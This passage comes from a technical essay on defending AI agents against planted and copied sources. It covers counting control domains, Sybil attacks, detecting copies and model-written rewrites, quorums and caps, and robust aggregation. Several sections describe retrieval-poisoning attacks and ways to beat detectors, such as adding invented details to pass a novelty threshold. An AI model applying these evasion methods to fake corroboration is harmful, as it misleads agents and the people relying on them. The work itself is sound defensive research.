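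Counting each domain as one source only works if the agent knows which domain a report really came from. Pandey and colleagues assume that every report carries an origin identifier that nobody else can forge. When they removed this authentication from their simulation, attackers who invented extra sources succeeded every time. On the open web, an encrypted connection can confirm that a page came from a particular web address, but it doesn't show who runs the site or whether the same person runs others.

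### How much corroboration survives

Pandey and colleagues applied this approach to the 70,966 sanctioned entities mentioned earlier, using data from OpenSanctions, which collects sanctions lists from around the world. They counted the authorities listing each entity before and after merging lists from the same jurisdiction or body.

| Authorities behind the entity | Every list separate | Lists merged |
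|---|---|---|
| One | 62.5% | 74.6% |
| Two or more | 37.5% | 25.4% |
| Three or more | 22.7% | 14.9% |
| Four or more | 14.5% | 11.7% |

After merging, almost a third of the entities that had seemed to have a second source no longer had one. The true amount of independent support is probably lower still, because merging by jurisdiction does not combine a national list with the UN list it copies, as in the worked example. Pandey and colleagues therefore treat these figures as upper bounds. For more accurate figures, they would have to compare the sanctions programme, the measure and the legal basis behind each listing.

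Their second test concerns software. Programmers download ready-made packages from public registries, and an attacker who swaps a package for a malicious one can reach everyone who installs it. It is therefore useful to confirm that a package really comes from the code repository it names. Pandey and colleagues looked for three witnesses to this in npm, the main registry for JavaScript:

- the repository address listed in the registry
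- a signed record of how and from what code someone built the package
- a statement in the repository itself that it produces the package

One study covered 20 widely used packages and everything they depend on, 450 packages in total. About 16% seemed to have all three witnesses. But in every case GitHub's automated build service had produced the signed record, and the statement in the repository was also hosted on GitHub, so an attacker who took over the repository could forge both. Counting the two as one control domain left no package with three independent witnesses. In a check of 300 packages on PyPI, the registry for Python, 32% seemed to have three witnesses, but again none had three independent ones.

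Two sources are still useful because an agent can stop when they disagree, even if it can't tell which is right. In a simulated attack on the npm registry, a rule that required the sources to agree accepted none of the malicious substitutions, while a system that trusted the registry alone accepted them all.

Even the count of two depends on how the designer defines a source. GitHub has owned npm since 2020, so grouping by owner makes the npm registry and the GitHub repository one source. PyPI and GitHub would still count as two, because PyPI belongs to the Python Software Foundation, a separate non-profit. A designer who worries about a takeover of GitHub as a company should count npm and GitHub as one source. If the concern is stolen passwords, the package's maintainer matters more than the owner, since one person may be able to change both the repository and the registry entry.

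Almost any two sources share a dependency, such as a cloud provider or a payment company. If the dependency sets included all of these, most counts of independent sources would fall to one and the agent would rarely act. The designer therefore has to decide which kinds of compromise the rule should withstand, and include only the domains that those compromises could affect.

If the same model reads every source, the sources share a dependency on that model, and a fault in it could make several honest sources appear to agree on a false value. Pandey and colleagues checked for this with 654 readings of honest payment documents in each of six set-ups. No two honest sources produced the same wrong value. This puts the rate below about 2% for documents of that kind, but it doesn't rule out a rarer fault or a malicious model provider.

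### What a new identity costs

The standard treatment of the Sybil attack is *The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 paper by John Douceur, a researcher at Microsoft. He considered a network whose members know one another only through messages, with no authority to certify identities. A member can still test whether two identities belong to different machines by demanding a scarce resource, such as computing power, from both. If every identity has to solve a difficult puzzle within the same minute, one ordinary computer cannot pass as a hundred.

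Douceur proved that such tests have severe limits. An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest member can pass as ρ members, rounded down. If the network must admit people with cheap phones, someone with a data centre can hold thousands of identities. If the tests do not happen at the same time, the attacker can reuse the same machines to create unlimited identities. Letting members vouch for newcomers does not solve the problem either. If the network accepts anyone for whom q members vouch, an attacker with q identities can add unlimited others.

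He concluded that without a central authority, the attack is always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about how equal the members' resources are and how well they coordinate. The result also applies well to web search. No one tests websites simultaneously, and a .com address costs around ten dollars a year, so an attacker could meet a five-domain quorum for about fifty dollars. Links and citations between websites are a form of vouching. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, planted pages that cited one another were more persuasive on average than pages that merely agreed.

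An agent with a closed set of sources can largely avoid the problem. For payments, Pandey and colleagues fix the eligible sources before the agent reads any untrusted document. The firm already knows its bank and order system, so an invoice cannot be used to add a new source that supports it. An agent that searches the open web has no such list for most questions, so it can only make false identities harder to create.

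A requirement helps prevent fake sources only if an attacker has to meet it separately for each identity. Charging a fee for each domain does this, but a small fee will hardly deter an attacker who hopes to divert a $50,000 payment. Official company registration costs more and leaves a record, but one owner can register several companies. A minimum age is harder to meet quickly, but an attacker can plan ahead or buy an old web address.

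Pandey and colleagues checked 307 legitimate code repositories against an age and reputation test. The median repository was 11 years old and had 260 stars, which are public endorsements by GitHub users. About 74% met a modest standard of two years, 50 stars and three contributors, so the test would exclude about a quarter of them. Pandey and colleagues argue that someone who publishes an imitation package cannot fake such a record. That seems too strong for stars, which people buy and sell, but more plausible for age and a long history of work by others.

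They do not count reputation as a separate source. A repository's age is evidence that it is well established, but not that a particular package came from it. Reputation can help decide which sources to count, but it should not add to the count. And however hard it is to establish a new identity, an attacker can still break into an old, respected website and use its identity.

### An order for assigning origins

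Full dependency sets are practical for sanctions lists and software packages, where the records already name the responsible bodies. For ordinary web pages, a designer will have to start with cheap rules and add detail where it matters most. A reasonable order is:

1. If the task has a known set of sources, list them and their control domains before the agent reads anything. The agent will then reject a legitimate new source until someone adds it.
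2. Otherwise, merge passages into pages, and pages into websites. The website should be the part of the address that someone actually registers, such as bbc.co.uk, rather than co.uk or a subdomain. On public platforms the agent should also record the account. This step still treats one owner's ten websites, or one person's ten accounts, as ten sources.
3. Merge websites with the same owner, using a table that a person maintains. The table can begin with the sites the agent retrieves most, since a few domains often supply a large share of its evidence. It will miss hidden owners, and it will merge newspapers that have one owner but separate newsrooms.
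4. Add any source that a report credits, such as a news agency or a court document, to the report's dependency set. This misses reuse without credit, which is the job of copy detection.
5. For actions that are costly or hard to reverse, find out who else could alter the reports, including hosting companies, contractors and build services. The answer may be out of date as soon as a password changes hands.
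6. Put every report whose origin is still unknown into one shared "unknown" origin. This will merge many small, honest websites that have no connection to one another.

The fourth step needs a safeguard because an attacker can write "according to the United Nations" on any page. If the agent assigned that page to the UN alone, it would count the attacker's claim as the UN's. The agent should therefore add the UN to the page's dependency set while keeping the website that published it. More generally, the agent can use a report's account of its own origin to lower the source count, but never to raise it.

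Pandey and colleagues group all sources of unknown origin under one shared origin. They argue that missing information then leads only to more abstentions and never to a wrong action. This is true of their rule, which abstains when too many origins disagree, but not of a simple majority vote. Suppose three small honest websites have no known owner, while an attacker has registered two companies with complete paperwork. The honest sites win by three to two if they are counted separately, but lose by two to one if they are merged into one unknown origin.

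The assignments also need upkeep. Pandey and colleagues consider a quarterly review enough for sanctions authorities and software registries, whose structure changes slowly. News websites change owners with less notice, so a designer may want to check the most influential ones more often. The agent should keep the dependency sets of claims it has accepted. When a source turns out to be a fabricator, as Curveball and one of his supposed corroborators did, the agent can find every conclusion that relied on it and recount the remaining support.

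## Detecting copies and rewrites

When a website reuses a story without credit, an agent that relies on declared origins counts one source as two. To find the link, the agent has to compare the text of the reports. This works well for word-for-word reuse but much less well for rewrites. In some cases, no comparison can show whether one report came from the other.

### Near-identical text

The usual method splits each document into shingles, which are short runs of consecutive words. Here are three sentences about Tarn Bridge:

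- **A:** Tarn Bridge will close to lorries on Monday
- **B:** Tarn Bridge will close to all lorries on Monday
- **C:** Lorries cannot cross Tarn Bridge from Monday

A has six shingles of three words ("Tarn Bridge will", "Bridge will close" and so on), and B has seven. They have four in common, which makes nine distinct shingles in total. The Jaccard similarity of two documents is the number of shingles they share divided by the number of distinct shingles in both:

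J(A, B) = 4 ÷ 9 ≈ 0.44

The extra word in B has a large effect only because the sentences are short. In a long article, an extra word would change a few shingles out of hundreds. Sentence C means the same as A but shares no three-word shingle with it, so their similarity is 0.

Broder's *On the resemblance and containment of documents* (1997) describes this measure and a trade-off in shingle length. Single-word shingles ignore word order, so a scrambled document would match the original perfectly. Long shingles are too sensitive to small edits, because one changed word alters every shingle that contains it.

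Checking every pair among 200,000 articles would take about 20 billion comparisons of long shingle lists. MinHash, a technique from the same paper, replaces each list with a short summary. A hash function gives every shingle a number that is effectively random but always the same for the same shingle, and the system records only the lowest number in each document. Across A and B, each of the nine distinct shingles is equally likely to have the lowest number. A and B have the same lowest number exactly when one of the four shared shingles has it, so the chance of a match is 4/9, the same as their Jaccard similarity.

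A single match or mismatch is weak evidence, so the system repeats the process with many hash functions and estimates similarity as the share that match. With 64 hash functions, the estimate is typically off by about 0.06 when the true similarity is 0.6. Locality-sensitive hashing then groups the documents so that the system compares only those whose summaries partly match.

Broder reported a test on more than 30 million web pages. With a threshold of 50% similarity, about 40% of the pages belonged to a cluster of near-duplicates, so copying was already common on the early web.

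### What the method finds in the news

Metales and colleagues used MinHash for the news measurement mentioned at the start. They took articles from 6,877 outlets, dated 2017 to 2019, and split the first 2,000 characters of each into five-word shingles. They linked articles from different outlets if the estimated similarity was at least 0.6. The real share of copied articles must be higher than the 18.9% they found, because the sample contained only about 28% of the full collection and was missing the matching articles for many copies.

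They then labelled 150 of the linked pairs by the reason for the match:

| Reason for the match | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both outlets carried the same news agency story | 52 |
| The outlets had the same owner and shared content | 40 |
| The outlets licensed the same column or broadcast material | 22 |
| Both reproduced the same press release | 8 |
| One outlet republished the other's article | 1 |
| Detector error | 27 |

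An AI assistant drafted these labels, and two of the researchers checked a sample without seeing the drafts. They agreed with each other every time on whether a pair was really dependent, but sometimes disagreed on the reason.

All 27 errors came from boilerplate such as login pages, paywall notices and report templates. When Metales and colleagues deleted every line that occurred in at least 20 articles, the share of correct links rose from 82% to 97%, but they lost seven real links. A designer should probably do the same, since each false link can keep an independent source from being counted.

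A system that joins similar pairs of articles into chains can treat very different articles as one source. If A resembles B and B resembles C, the system will group all three even if A differs a lot from C. This rarely mattered in this sample, where 98% of the articles in chains of three or more were direct near-copies of the earliest article in their chain.

To see what the detector missed, Metales and colleagues made altered copies of 200 articles. They edited one set the way a newspaper might edit an agency story, removing the credit and the first line and cutting the last 30%. The detector linked 92% of these to the originals. They also had three language models (phi4, Llama 3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) reword every article while keeping all the facts, names and numbers. The detector linked none of these 600 rewrites to the originals.

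### Comparing meaning

One way to look for rewrites is to compare what the texts mean. An embedding model converts each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar content get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how close two lists are, with a maximum of 1.

Lee and Kim tried this on the groups of six copies and six rewrites from their benchmark, using simple word overlap and an embedding model called E5:

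| Filter | Copied groups flagged | Rewritten groups flagged | Honest pairs on the same topic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap of at least 0.60 | 100% | 0% | Not reported |
| E5 similarity of at least 0.90 | 100% | 98.6% | 12.1% |
| E5 similarity of at least 0.95 | 100% | 85.8% | 1.8% |
| E5 similarity of at least 0.99 | 100% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

The detection column covers groups of six passages, but the false-alarm column covers single pairs, which makes the middle E5 threshold look like a better compromise than it is. Ten honest passages on one topic form 45 pairs. If each pair had an independent 1.8% chance of a false match, at least one would occur about 56% of the time. At the 0.90 threshold, the agent could expect five or six false matches among the same passages.

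Lee and Kim also tried a filter based on how predictable the text was to a language model, and another that reworded the question to see whether the planted passages still came up. Both flagged over 95% of the copied and the rewritten groups, but without a false-alarm rate it is hard to know whether they are usable.

Rewrites are hard to distinguish from independent reports of the same event because both have much the same meaning. In the news experiments by Metales and colleagues, median similarity to the original ranged from 0.84 to 0.94 for independent reports and from 0.89 to 0.98 for rewrites, depending on the embedding model.

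### Looking for new names and numbers

Metales and colleagues therefore asked whether a later report adds anything. A reporter who covers an event independently will usually find another witness, figure or quotation, while someone who only rewords an article has nothing to add. Their entity-novelty test extracts the people, organisations, places, dates, amounts and quoted passages from each report. With E(o) as the items in the earlier report o and E(r) as those in the later report r, the novelty of r is:

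N(r | o) = (number of items in E(r) that are not in E(o)) ÷ (number of items in E(r))

If the result is below 0.4, the test treats r as a copy of o. Suppose the *Valley Herald*'s story names Tarn Bridge, Monday, the county council, an 18-tonne limit and an engineer. The *Tarn Today* version replaces the engineer with a nearby village. One of its five items is new, so its novelty is 0.2 and the test treats it as a copy of the *Herald*'s story. A regional newspaper's story that shares only the bridge and the day, and adds three other items, scores 0.6 and counts separately.

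The test caught 91% of phi4's rewrites, 90% of Gemini's and 81% of Llama's. Metales and colleagues then told phi4 to add three or four invented details so that its articles would look like original reporting, and the catch rate fell to 74%. For comparison, they labelled pairs of real articles by hand and found 100 that reported the same event independently and 63 that came from the same source. The results depend on the threshold:

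| Threshold | Plain rewrites flagged | Rewrites with invented details flagged | Independent reports flagged | Real same-source articles flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 76% | 47% | 0% | 11% |
| 0.4 | 91% | 74% | 1% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 86% | 5% | 30% |

The novelty threshold was fixed at 0.4 before the test was run. An attacker who knows the threshold can work out how much to invent. If an article repeats 12 items from the original, adding 8 invented ones brings its novelty to 0.4, which is enough to pass.

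Quotations added nothing, since names and numbers alone did at least as well. TF-IDF, a much older method that compares words and gives more weight to rare ones, was about as good at separating phi4's plain rewrites from the 100 independent reports, perhaps because names are mostly rare words.

The test also does not compare what reports claim about the entities in them. "The minister confirmed the closure" and "the minister denied the closure" contain the same entities, so the test could merge two reports that contradict each other. Merging only reports that support the same answer is safer and leaves contradictions for the agent to handle.

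Even a high catch rate may not protect a quorum of two, because one missed copy is enough to supply the second source. If each of ten rewrites had an independent 9% chance of escaping detection, at least one would escape 61% of the time. When Metales and colleagues had phi4 rewrite 20 articles ten times each, at least one rewrite escaped for 15% of the articles, or 50% when phi4 added invented details. These rates are lower than independent errors would give because the escapes cluster in articles that are easy to disguise. An attacker with a copy of the detector could look for such articles.

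### Articles that journalists rewrite

The weakest result in the table is the 17% for real articles from the same source. A journalist who reworks an agency story or press release often adds local names and figures, so the article passes as new information even if its central claim comes entirely from the original.

No method that Metales and colleagues tried was reliable here, but plain shingle overlap did best. Given one same-source pair and one independent pair, it ranked the same-source pair as more similar 90% of the time. The entity tests were right a little over 60% of the time, against 50% for guessing. All of these pairs had a similarity below 0.2, under the usual threshold of 0.6, but some contained long passages from the original. Searching for any long shared passage may therefore find links that an overall similarity score misses.

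Translation removes even those passages. *Rewrite the News* (Kuntur, Smirnova and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,037 English articles from the Slovenian Press Agency with 237,551 articles it had received from 15 foreign agencies in seven languages. The Slovenian agency has few correspondents abroad, so its journalists build stories from foreign reports. Only 4.4% of the sentence matches were one-to-one. In the rest, the same sentence appeared in several matches, which suggests that journalists had merged, split or summarised the material.

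Kuntur and colleagues report that 52% of Slovenian articles contain reused content, but their table lists 387 matched articles, which would be 37%. Both figures depend on an embedding threshold that also counts many sentences with different meanings as matches.

They used publication times to reject impossible matches. An article cannot copy something its author had not yet received, and this check removed 4,428 of the 8,432 sentence pairs. Since more than half of the apparent copies were impossible, some that passed are probably coincidences too. For each remaining sentence, they took the earliest match as the likely origin. Timing is useful here because the agency itself recorded when each foreign article arrived. A publisher can put any date on a web page, so an agent should prefer the time at which a search engine or archive first recorded the page.

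### Shared mistakes

Shared mistakes are evidence of copying even when the wording differs. A question usually has one right answer and many possible wrong ones, so two independent sources will often agree when they are right but rarely make the same mistake. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) turned this idea into a calculation for databases.

They start with the odds that one of two sources copies from the other, then adjust those odds for every item that both cover. The size of each adjustment depends on ε, the error rate of a source that works independently; n, the number of possible wrong values; and c, the share of its data that a copier copies. The last column uses the values they chose for a test on bookshops, ε = 0.2, n = 100 and c = 0.8:

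| The two sources give | Multiply the odds of copying by | In the bookshop test |
|---|---|---|
| The same right value | 1 − c + c ÷ (1 − ε) | 1.2 |
| The same wrong value | 1 − c + cn ÷ ε | 400 |
| Different values | 1 − c | 0.2 |

Suppose two bookshops list the same ten books, and the starting odds of copying are one to four. If they give the same correct author list for eight books and different lists for the other two, the probability of copying is 4%. If one of the eight shared lists is wrong, the probability rises to 93%.

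To detect copying, the system has to identify which values are wrong, but copied errors can win a vote. Dong and colleagues' program therefore estimates which sources copy from which, decides which values are true by a vote that gives suspected copies less weight, and then uses the result to estimate the copying again.

In one example, five sources list the employers of five researchers. Two of the sources copied from a third, with a few changes, and a plain vote gets three of the five employers wrong. The program initially estimates an 87% probability of copying between the other two sources, because they share three values. After it classifies those values as true, that probability drops to 18%, while the probability for the real copiers stays above 95%. The program then gets four employers right, and a version that also estimates each source's accuracy gets all five.

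The bookshop test used data from 877 online shops, and the researchers checked the results against the covers of 100 books. A plain vote gave the right authors for 71 of them. Accounting for copying raised this to 83, and also accounting for the shops' accuracy and the similarity between author lists raised it to 89.

An agent will rarely have enough data to detect copying from shared errors on a single question. Of about 385,000 pairs of bookshops, only 2,916 had at least ten books in common. Ten web pages about one bridge provide only one or two facts to compare for each pair. The operator would have to log what each source reported across many questions and search that log for shared errors.

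The factor of 400 also depends on the type of question, because it assumes 100 equally likely wrong answers. With only two possible wrong answers, a shared error multiplies the odds by about eight. A shared error is even weaker evidence of copying when it is a popular misconception or an outdated figure, since independent sources may well repeat it.

Dong and colleagues also simulated attackers who tried to plant false values among 25 ordinary sources. When every attacker copied everything from one ringleader, even 1,000 could not establish a single false value. But four attackers could establish one when the ringleader was right about everything else and the others picked about a fifth of their values at random. Planting five false values this way took more than 700 attackers. The method is therefore much better at exposing sources that lie repeatedly than at stopping a single well-prepared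 lie. Because it ignores wording, it might also reveal parties that collude repeatedly, which text comparison cannot do.

### What the texts cannot show

All of these methods infer copying from the reports' contents. Bara proves that this approach has a limit. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, each source is right 70% of the time, and the agent reads two reports that the claim is true.

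- **If the second report is a copy,** it adds nothing, and the probability that the claim is true is 0.70.
- **If the reports are independent,** the chance that both are right is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and the chance that both are wrong is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The probability that the claim is true is 0.49 ÷ (0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 0.845.

The agent sees the same two reports in both cases, so a rule that uses only their content must give the same answer, q, in both. The correct answers are about 0.145 apart, so q must be wrong by at least half of that, about 0.072, in one of the cases. Choosing q at random doesn't help, because the average error in at least one case is still that large. Knowing more about the sources' reliability wouldn't help either, since the proof already assumes that the agent knows it exactly.

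The unavoidable error of 0.072 grows with the number of reports. Five copies still justify a probability of only 0.70, while five independent reports justify about 0.986, so the error rises to about 0.14.

A rule can still be right on average. If half of all such pairs were copies, an answer of about 0.753 would be correct over many questions, though too high for every copied pair and too low for every independent one. This helps little against an attacker, who can make sure that the agent's question involves a copied pair.

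The proof assumes each report is only a verdict, with no style or detail to examine. Real articles contain more clues, and two long articles with identical wording are almost certainly related. The limit matters most when the text is equally consistent with copying and independent writing, as with a short factual statement or a skilful rewrite.

### Wording against ancestry

Bara also tested cases where estimates from one source were worded differently and estimates from separate sources were worded alike. In each of 200 fictional situations, a small language model read memos about a company and produced four estimates of its revenue. All four estimates came from one memo in half of the conditions, and from four separate memos, each with its own error, in the other half. A program then replaced the model's explanations with stock text, either similar or varied in wording, without changing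 the estimates, which gave four combinations of ancestry and wording.

A filter then used embeddings to group the reports by how similar their explanations were. Going from one memo to four raised the average number of groups by only 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero, while varying the wording raised it by about 1.4. A perfect filter would have found three more groups with four memos than with one, and its count would not have changed with the wording.

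At a threshold Bara had tuned on separate data, the filter wrongly merged 62% of the pairs that came from different memos but had similar wording, and wrongly separated 85% of the pairs that came from the same memo but had varied wording. No other threshold brought the higher of the two error rates below 85%. The mistakes also affected the final estimates. When all four reports came from one memo, the system's 95% ranges contained the true revenue 12.5 percentage points less often if the wording varied.

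This is a harsh test, because the stock text contained nothing from the memos and so could not be used to trace a report's origin. The entity test can catch ordinary rewrites because they keep names and figures. The experiment proves that a filter of this kind can fail almost completely, but it doesn't measure how often that would happen with real reports.

### What provenance records add

A provenance record documents where a report came from. It might be a registration number, a credit to a news agency, or a signed log of the documents a program used. It can settle cases where the texts alone are ambiguous.

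In medicine, the registration numbers of clinical trials can show whether papers rely on the same trial, even when their titles and wording differ. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) describes three papers that support erenumab, a drug that prevents migraines. The first is the main report of a trial called STRIVE, the second is a later analysis of the same trial, and the third is the main report of a separate trial, ARISE. The registration numbers show that only the first two papers share a trial.

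According to Krishna and colleagues, the Cochrane Handbook, a standard guide to reviewing medical evidence, says reviewers should link all reports of one study while keeping the useful information from each. A tool called Aggregator automates part of this by grouping papers that probably come from the same registered trial. An agent's software should also do this grouping, rather than leaving it to the model, because the model may identify two papers as coming from the same trial and still count both as independent support.

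News has no equivalent number, and articles credit their sources inconsistently. Metales and colleagues found that 9 of 167 pairs of articles with shared names and dates (about 5%) carried the same agency or press-release credit. When they read 40 of the 167 pairs closely, they found that 7 (about 18%) had the same source. The samples are small, but they suggest that credits reveal only a minority of shared sources.

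More detailed records support stronger conclusions. A list of original sources can show that two reports overlap, while a full history can show that a report derives entirely from others the agent has already read. Bara proves that such a report should not change the agent's belief. The exception is a report written by a language model, which may have corrected or added something from its training. The record would then have to list that training as another source.

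No record can prove that two reports are independent. Two studies with separate data, for example, may have drawn on the same unusual group of patients. Bara notes that if independent reports get more weight, sources have a motive to hide what they share. A digital signature can confirm who issued a record, but not that the record is complete or that the original source told the truth.

An agent should record "no link found" separately from "independent", and use "independent" only when someone has checked in advance that the sources are separate.

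## Choosing the cap and the quorum

Once the agent can count the origins behind a claim, the designer must choose how many of them have to agree (the quorum) and how much of the agent's reading any one of them may supply (the cap). Both numbers depend on f, the number of origins an attacker might control. Engineers building reliable computers from unreliable parts worked out much of the arithmetic decades ago.

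### Generals who must agree with one another

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes an army camped around a city, whose generals can communicate only by messenger. Some of the generals may be traitors. A commander sends an order to the lieutenants, and all loyal lieutenants must obey the same order. If the commander is loyal, they must obey the order he sent.

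Three generals cannot manage this if one may be a traitor. Suppose the commander tells Lieutenant 1 to attack, and Lieutenant 2 reports that the commander told him to retreat. Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent two different orders, and Lieutenant 1 can't tell which. If Lieutenant 2 is lying, the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 1 must attack. Both cases look the same to Lieutenant 1, so he must attack in both. But if the commander is the traitor, Lieutenant 2 must retreat for the same reason, so the two loyal lieutenants do different things.

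Coping with f traitors takes at least 3f + 1 generals. If 3f were enough, three generals could each play the parts of f of them and solve the three-general problem, which is impossible. With four generals and one traitor, the lieutenants can tell one another what they heard and follow the majority.

This limit applies to unsigned messages. If every general signs his messages and nobody can forge a signature, Lieutenant 2 cannot invent an order, and a commander who sends conflicting orders leaves signed proof. Lamport and colleagues showed that the problem is then solvable for any number of traitors.

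An agent that reads several sources has an easier task, because it only has to find out something the honest sources already know, not coordinate with them. The larger number matters when several agents have to act alike. For example, the haulage firm might run four dispatch agents that must all use Tarn Bridge or all avoid it, even if an attacker has taken over one of them. The agents could still agree on a wrong decision. Lamport and colleagues made this point about computers that vote on a faulty reading, and recommended separate input devices, such as several radars, for any important input.

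### What a single reader needs

Assume for now that honest origins always report the truth and that nobody can forge an origin's identity. If at most f origins are hostile, any claim with f + 1 supporters has at least one honest supporter and must be true. The quorum should therefore be at least f + 1. For the true claim to reach that quorum when every hostile origin opposes it, there must be enough honest origins:

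N − f ≥ f + 1, which means N > 2f

Pandey and colleagues call this guarantee exact-value tolerance, because the agent finds the right value whatever the hostile origins do. Under their weaker guarantee, safety with abstention, the agent may refuse to answer but never accepts a wrong value. A rule that requires every origin to agree provides the weaker guarantee as long as one origin is honest, so it can tolerate N − 1 hostile origins.

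| Hostile origins (f) | Generals needed to agree, with unsigned messages | Origins needed to find the right value | Origins needed to avoid a wrong value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 4 |

Pandey and colleagues' rule accepts a value if at most f origins disagree with it and no other value passes the same test. They tested the rule with 4,000 simulated attacks for each combination of N and f. It never accepted a wrong value when at least one origin was honest, and it always found the right value when N was greater than 2f.

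With a fixed number of origins, the designer can trade one kind of failure for the other. Suppose five origins all answer a yes-or-no question:

| Quorum | Hostile origins needed to block the true answer | Hostile origins needed to get the false answer accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 |

Raising the quorum makes it harder to plant a false answer but easier to make the agent abstain. At a quorum of five, a single outdated page would stop the agent from answering even if nobody was attacking it. A quorum of two is also possible, but it relies on the honest origins contradicting false claims. If two hostile origins make a false claim and the other three deny it, both answers reach the quorum and the agent abstains. If the other three have nothing on the subject, the agent accepts the false claim.

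### When no rule can decide safely

Pandey and colleagues call an answer feasible if corrupting at most f control domains could explain every report that disagrees with it. They also prove, more generally, that a rule that must never be wrong may accept an answer only if it is the only feasible one.

The proof resembles the argument about Lieutenant 1. If two answers are both feasible, each is true in some possible world where f or fewer corrupt domains produced the reports against it. The corrupt domains differ between the two worlds, but the agent sees the same reports in both. Whichever answer it accepts would be wrong in one of them, so it has to abstain. If only one answer is feasible, that answer is true in every world the designer's assumption allows, and the agent can accept it.

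So no safe rule can abstain less often than this one. If the agent refuses too many questions, the designer has to find more evidence or assume a smaller f.

The theorem covers all the facts in a decision together, which sometimes settles a question that would be undecidable alone. Suppose the council says a bridge is open with a weight limit of 18 tonnes, and a local newspaper says it is closed with a limit of 7.5 tonnes. An engineering firm also gives the limit as 18 tonnes but does not mention whether the bridge is open. Only the council and the newspaper address that question, and they disagree. But if at most one origin is corrupt (f = 1), the newspaper's weight limit must be wrong, because it could be right only if both the council and the engineers were corrupt. The newspaper is therefore the corrupt origin, so the council is honest and the bridge is open.

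This inference is risky with ordinary sources because it treats every error as corruption. A newspaper that misprints a weight limit may still be right about a closure. Pandey and colleagues' system decides each fact separately. This approach is also safe, and although it leads to more abstentions, it seems the better choice for news and web pages.

An agent needs more reports when sources share dependencies. If f corrupt domains can alter b reports, the condition for finding the right value becomes N > 2b, where N is now the number of reports. In the earlier sanctions example, corrupting the United Nations altered four of the five lists. To find the right answer by vote, an agent would have needed at least nine lists, with no more than four that a single corruption could alter.

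### Honest mistakes and missing answers

Real sources make mistakes, and many have nothing to report on a given question. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) studies a related difficulty with AI agents that vote on whether to approve a change to a computer system. Even if every agent follows the voting procedure correctly, enough of them may approve a harmful change for it to pass, because they share a model or rely on the same misleading evidence.

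Their conditions carry over to sources. Let e be the largest number of honest origins likely to make the same mistake, and u the number of honest origins likely not to support the truth, either because they are mistaken or because they have no answer. The quorum q then has to satisfy:

f + e < q ≤ N − f − u

The left side keeps hostile and mistaken origins from reaching the quorum together. The right side ensures that enough honest origins remain to reach it in support of the truth. If a designer allows for one hostile origin, one honest mistake and two missing answers, e is one and u is three. The quorum must then be at least three, and the agent needs seven origins. If the designer allowed only for the hostile origin, three origins and a quorum of two would be enough. The designer should assume that the honest mistake could match the attacker's lie, since an attacker can pick a falsehood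 that an outdated page already supports.

Designers can estimate e and u from questions with known answers, such as those in the exposure test. He and Yu recommend using the cautious end of the estimated range and measuring again whenever the models or retrieval sources change.

They also prove that adding voters with the same weakness does not help. If one shared fault can mislead enough voters to fill the quorum, the chance of a wrong approval is at least the chance of that fault. For sources, this means if a news agency's clients can fill the quorum by themselves, the agent will be wrong at least as often as the agency.

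Missing answers create another problem if the agent takes a majority of whichever origins respond. Suppose a designer chooses seven origins to withstand three hostile ones, but only four have covered the story, including all three hostile ones, which now form a majority. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) makes the equivalent point about machines that train a model together, where protection depends on the hostile share of those taking part in a given round. The quorum should therefore be a fixed number of matching answers, not a majority of the answers received. With a quorum of four, the agent would abstain in this example.

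Tests on ordinary questions can't measure f, because it depends on who might attack and what resources they would have. A rough calculation can still show how much extra origins help. If each origin has an independent 5% chance of being hostile, a hostile majority occurs about 0.7% of the time among three origins and 0.1% among five. If the chance is 40%, the figures are 35% and 32%, so adding poor sources hardly helps. The risk is higher than these figures suggest if an attacker targets several origins at once.

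### Putting a cap in the same terms

With a cap of c passages per origin, f hostile origins can supply up to fc passages. If the agent reads ten passages and takes at most two from each origin, two hostile origins can hold four of them, but three can hold six. To keep hostile passages in the minority among P passages, the designer needs fc < P/2. If s = c/P is the largest share that one origin may have, the condition is:

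s < 1/(2f)

The cap therefore has to be below 50% to withstand one hostile origin, below 25% for two and below about 17% for three.

This works only if other origins fill the remaining places. Suppose two hostile origins supply two passages each, and the agent finds only three honest origins with one passage each. No origin has exceeded the cap of two, but four of the seven passages are hostile. To rule this out when an honest origin may supply only one passage, the honest origins must outnumber the hostile passages:

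N − f > fc, which means N > f(c + 1)

With a cap of one passage per origin, the condition is again N > 2f. A cap of two requires N > 3f, so withstanding two hostile origins takes seven origins instead of five. However, with a cap of one, the agent may lose useful detail from long documents.

The designer could instead apply the limit to the passages the agent keeps, so that no origin supplies more than, say, 20% of them. That requires at least five origins, and in general a cap of s requires at least 1/s origins. Since s must be at least 1/N but less than 1/(2f), N must again be greater than 2f.

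These calculations give every passage one vote, but a language model may weigh passages unequally. In Pradhan and Goley's experiment, a lone dissenter moved some models about two-thirds of the way to its own figure. A weighted average would give the same result if the dissenter counted about six times as much as each of the other three sources. At that weight, hostile passages would have to make up less than one-seventh of the total to be outweighed by the rest, and one origin with two passages out of ten would exceed that limit. A cap is therefore much more reliable if software outside the model counts the answers.

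### Combining numbers

Sources that estimate a quantity rarely give exactly the same figure, so a quorum may never form. A robust aggregator is a formula that combines numbers while limiting the effect of a hostile minority. Most of the research comes from distributed machine learning, where many computers propose changes to one shared model. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that in this setting a single hostile participant can move an average, weighted or not, to any value by submitting a large enough number.

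Three common alternatives are:

- **Median:** take the middle value, or the average of the two middle values if N is even.
- **Trimmed mean:** remove the f highest and f lowest values, then average the rest.
- **Krum:** for each value, add up the squared distances to its N − f − 2 nearest neighbours, then choose the value with the lowest total.

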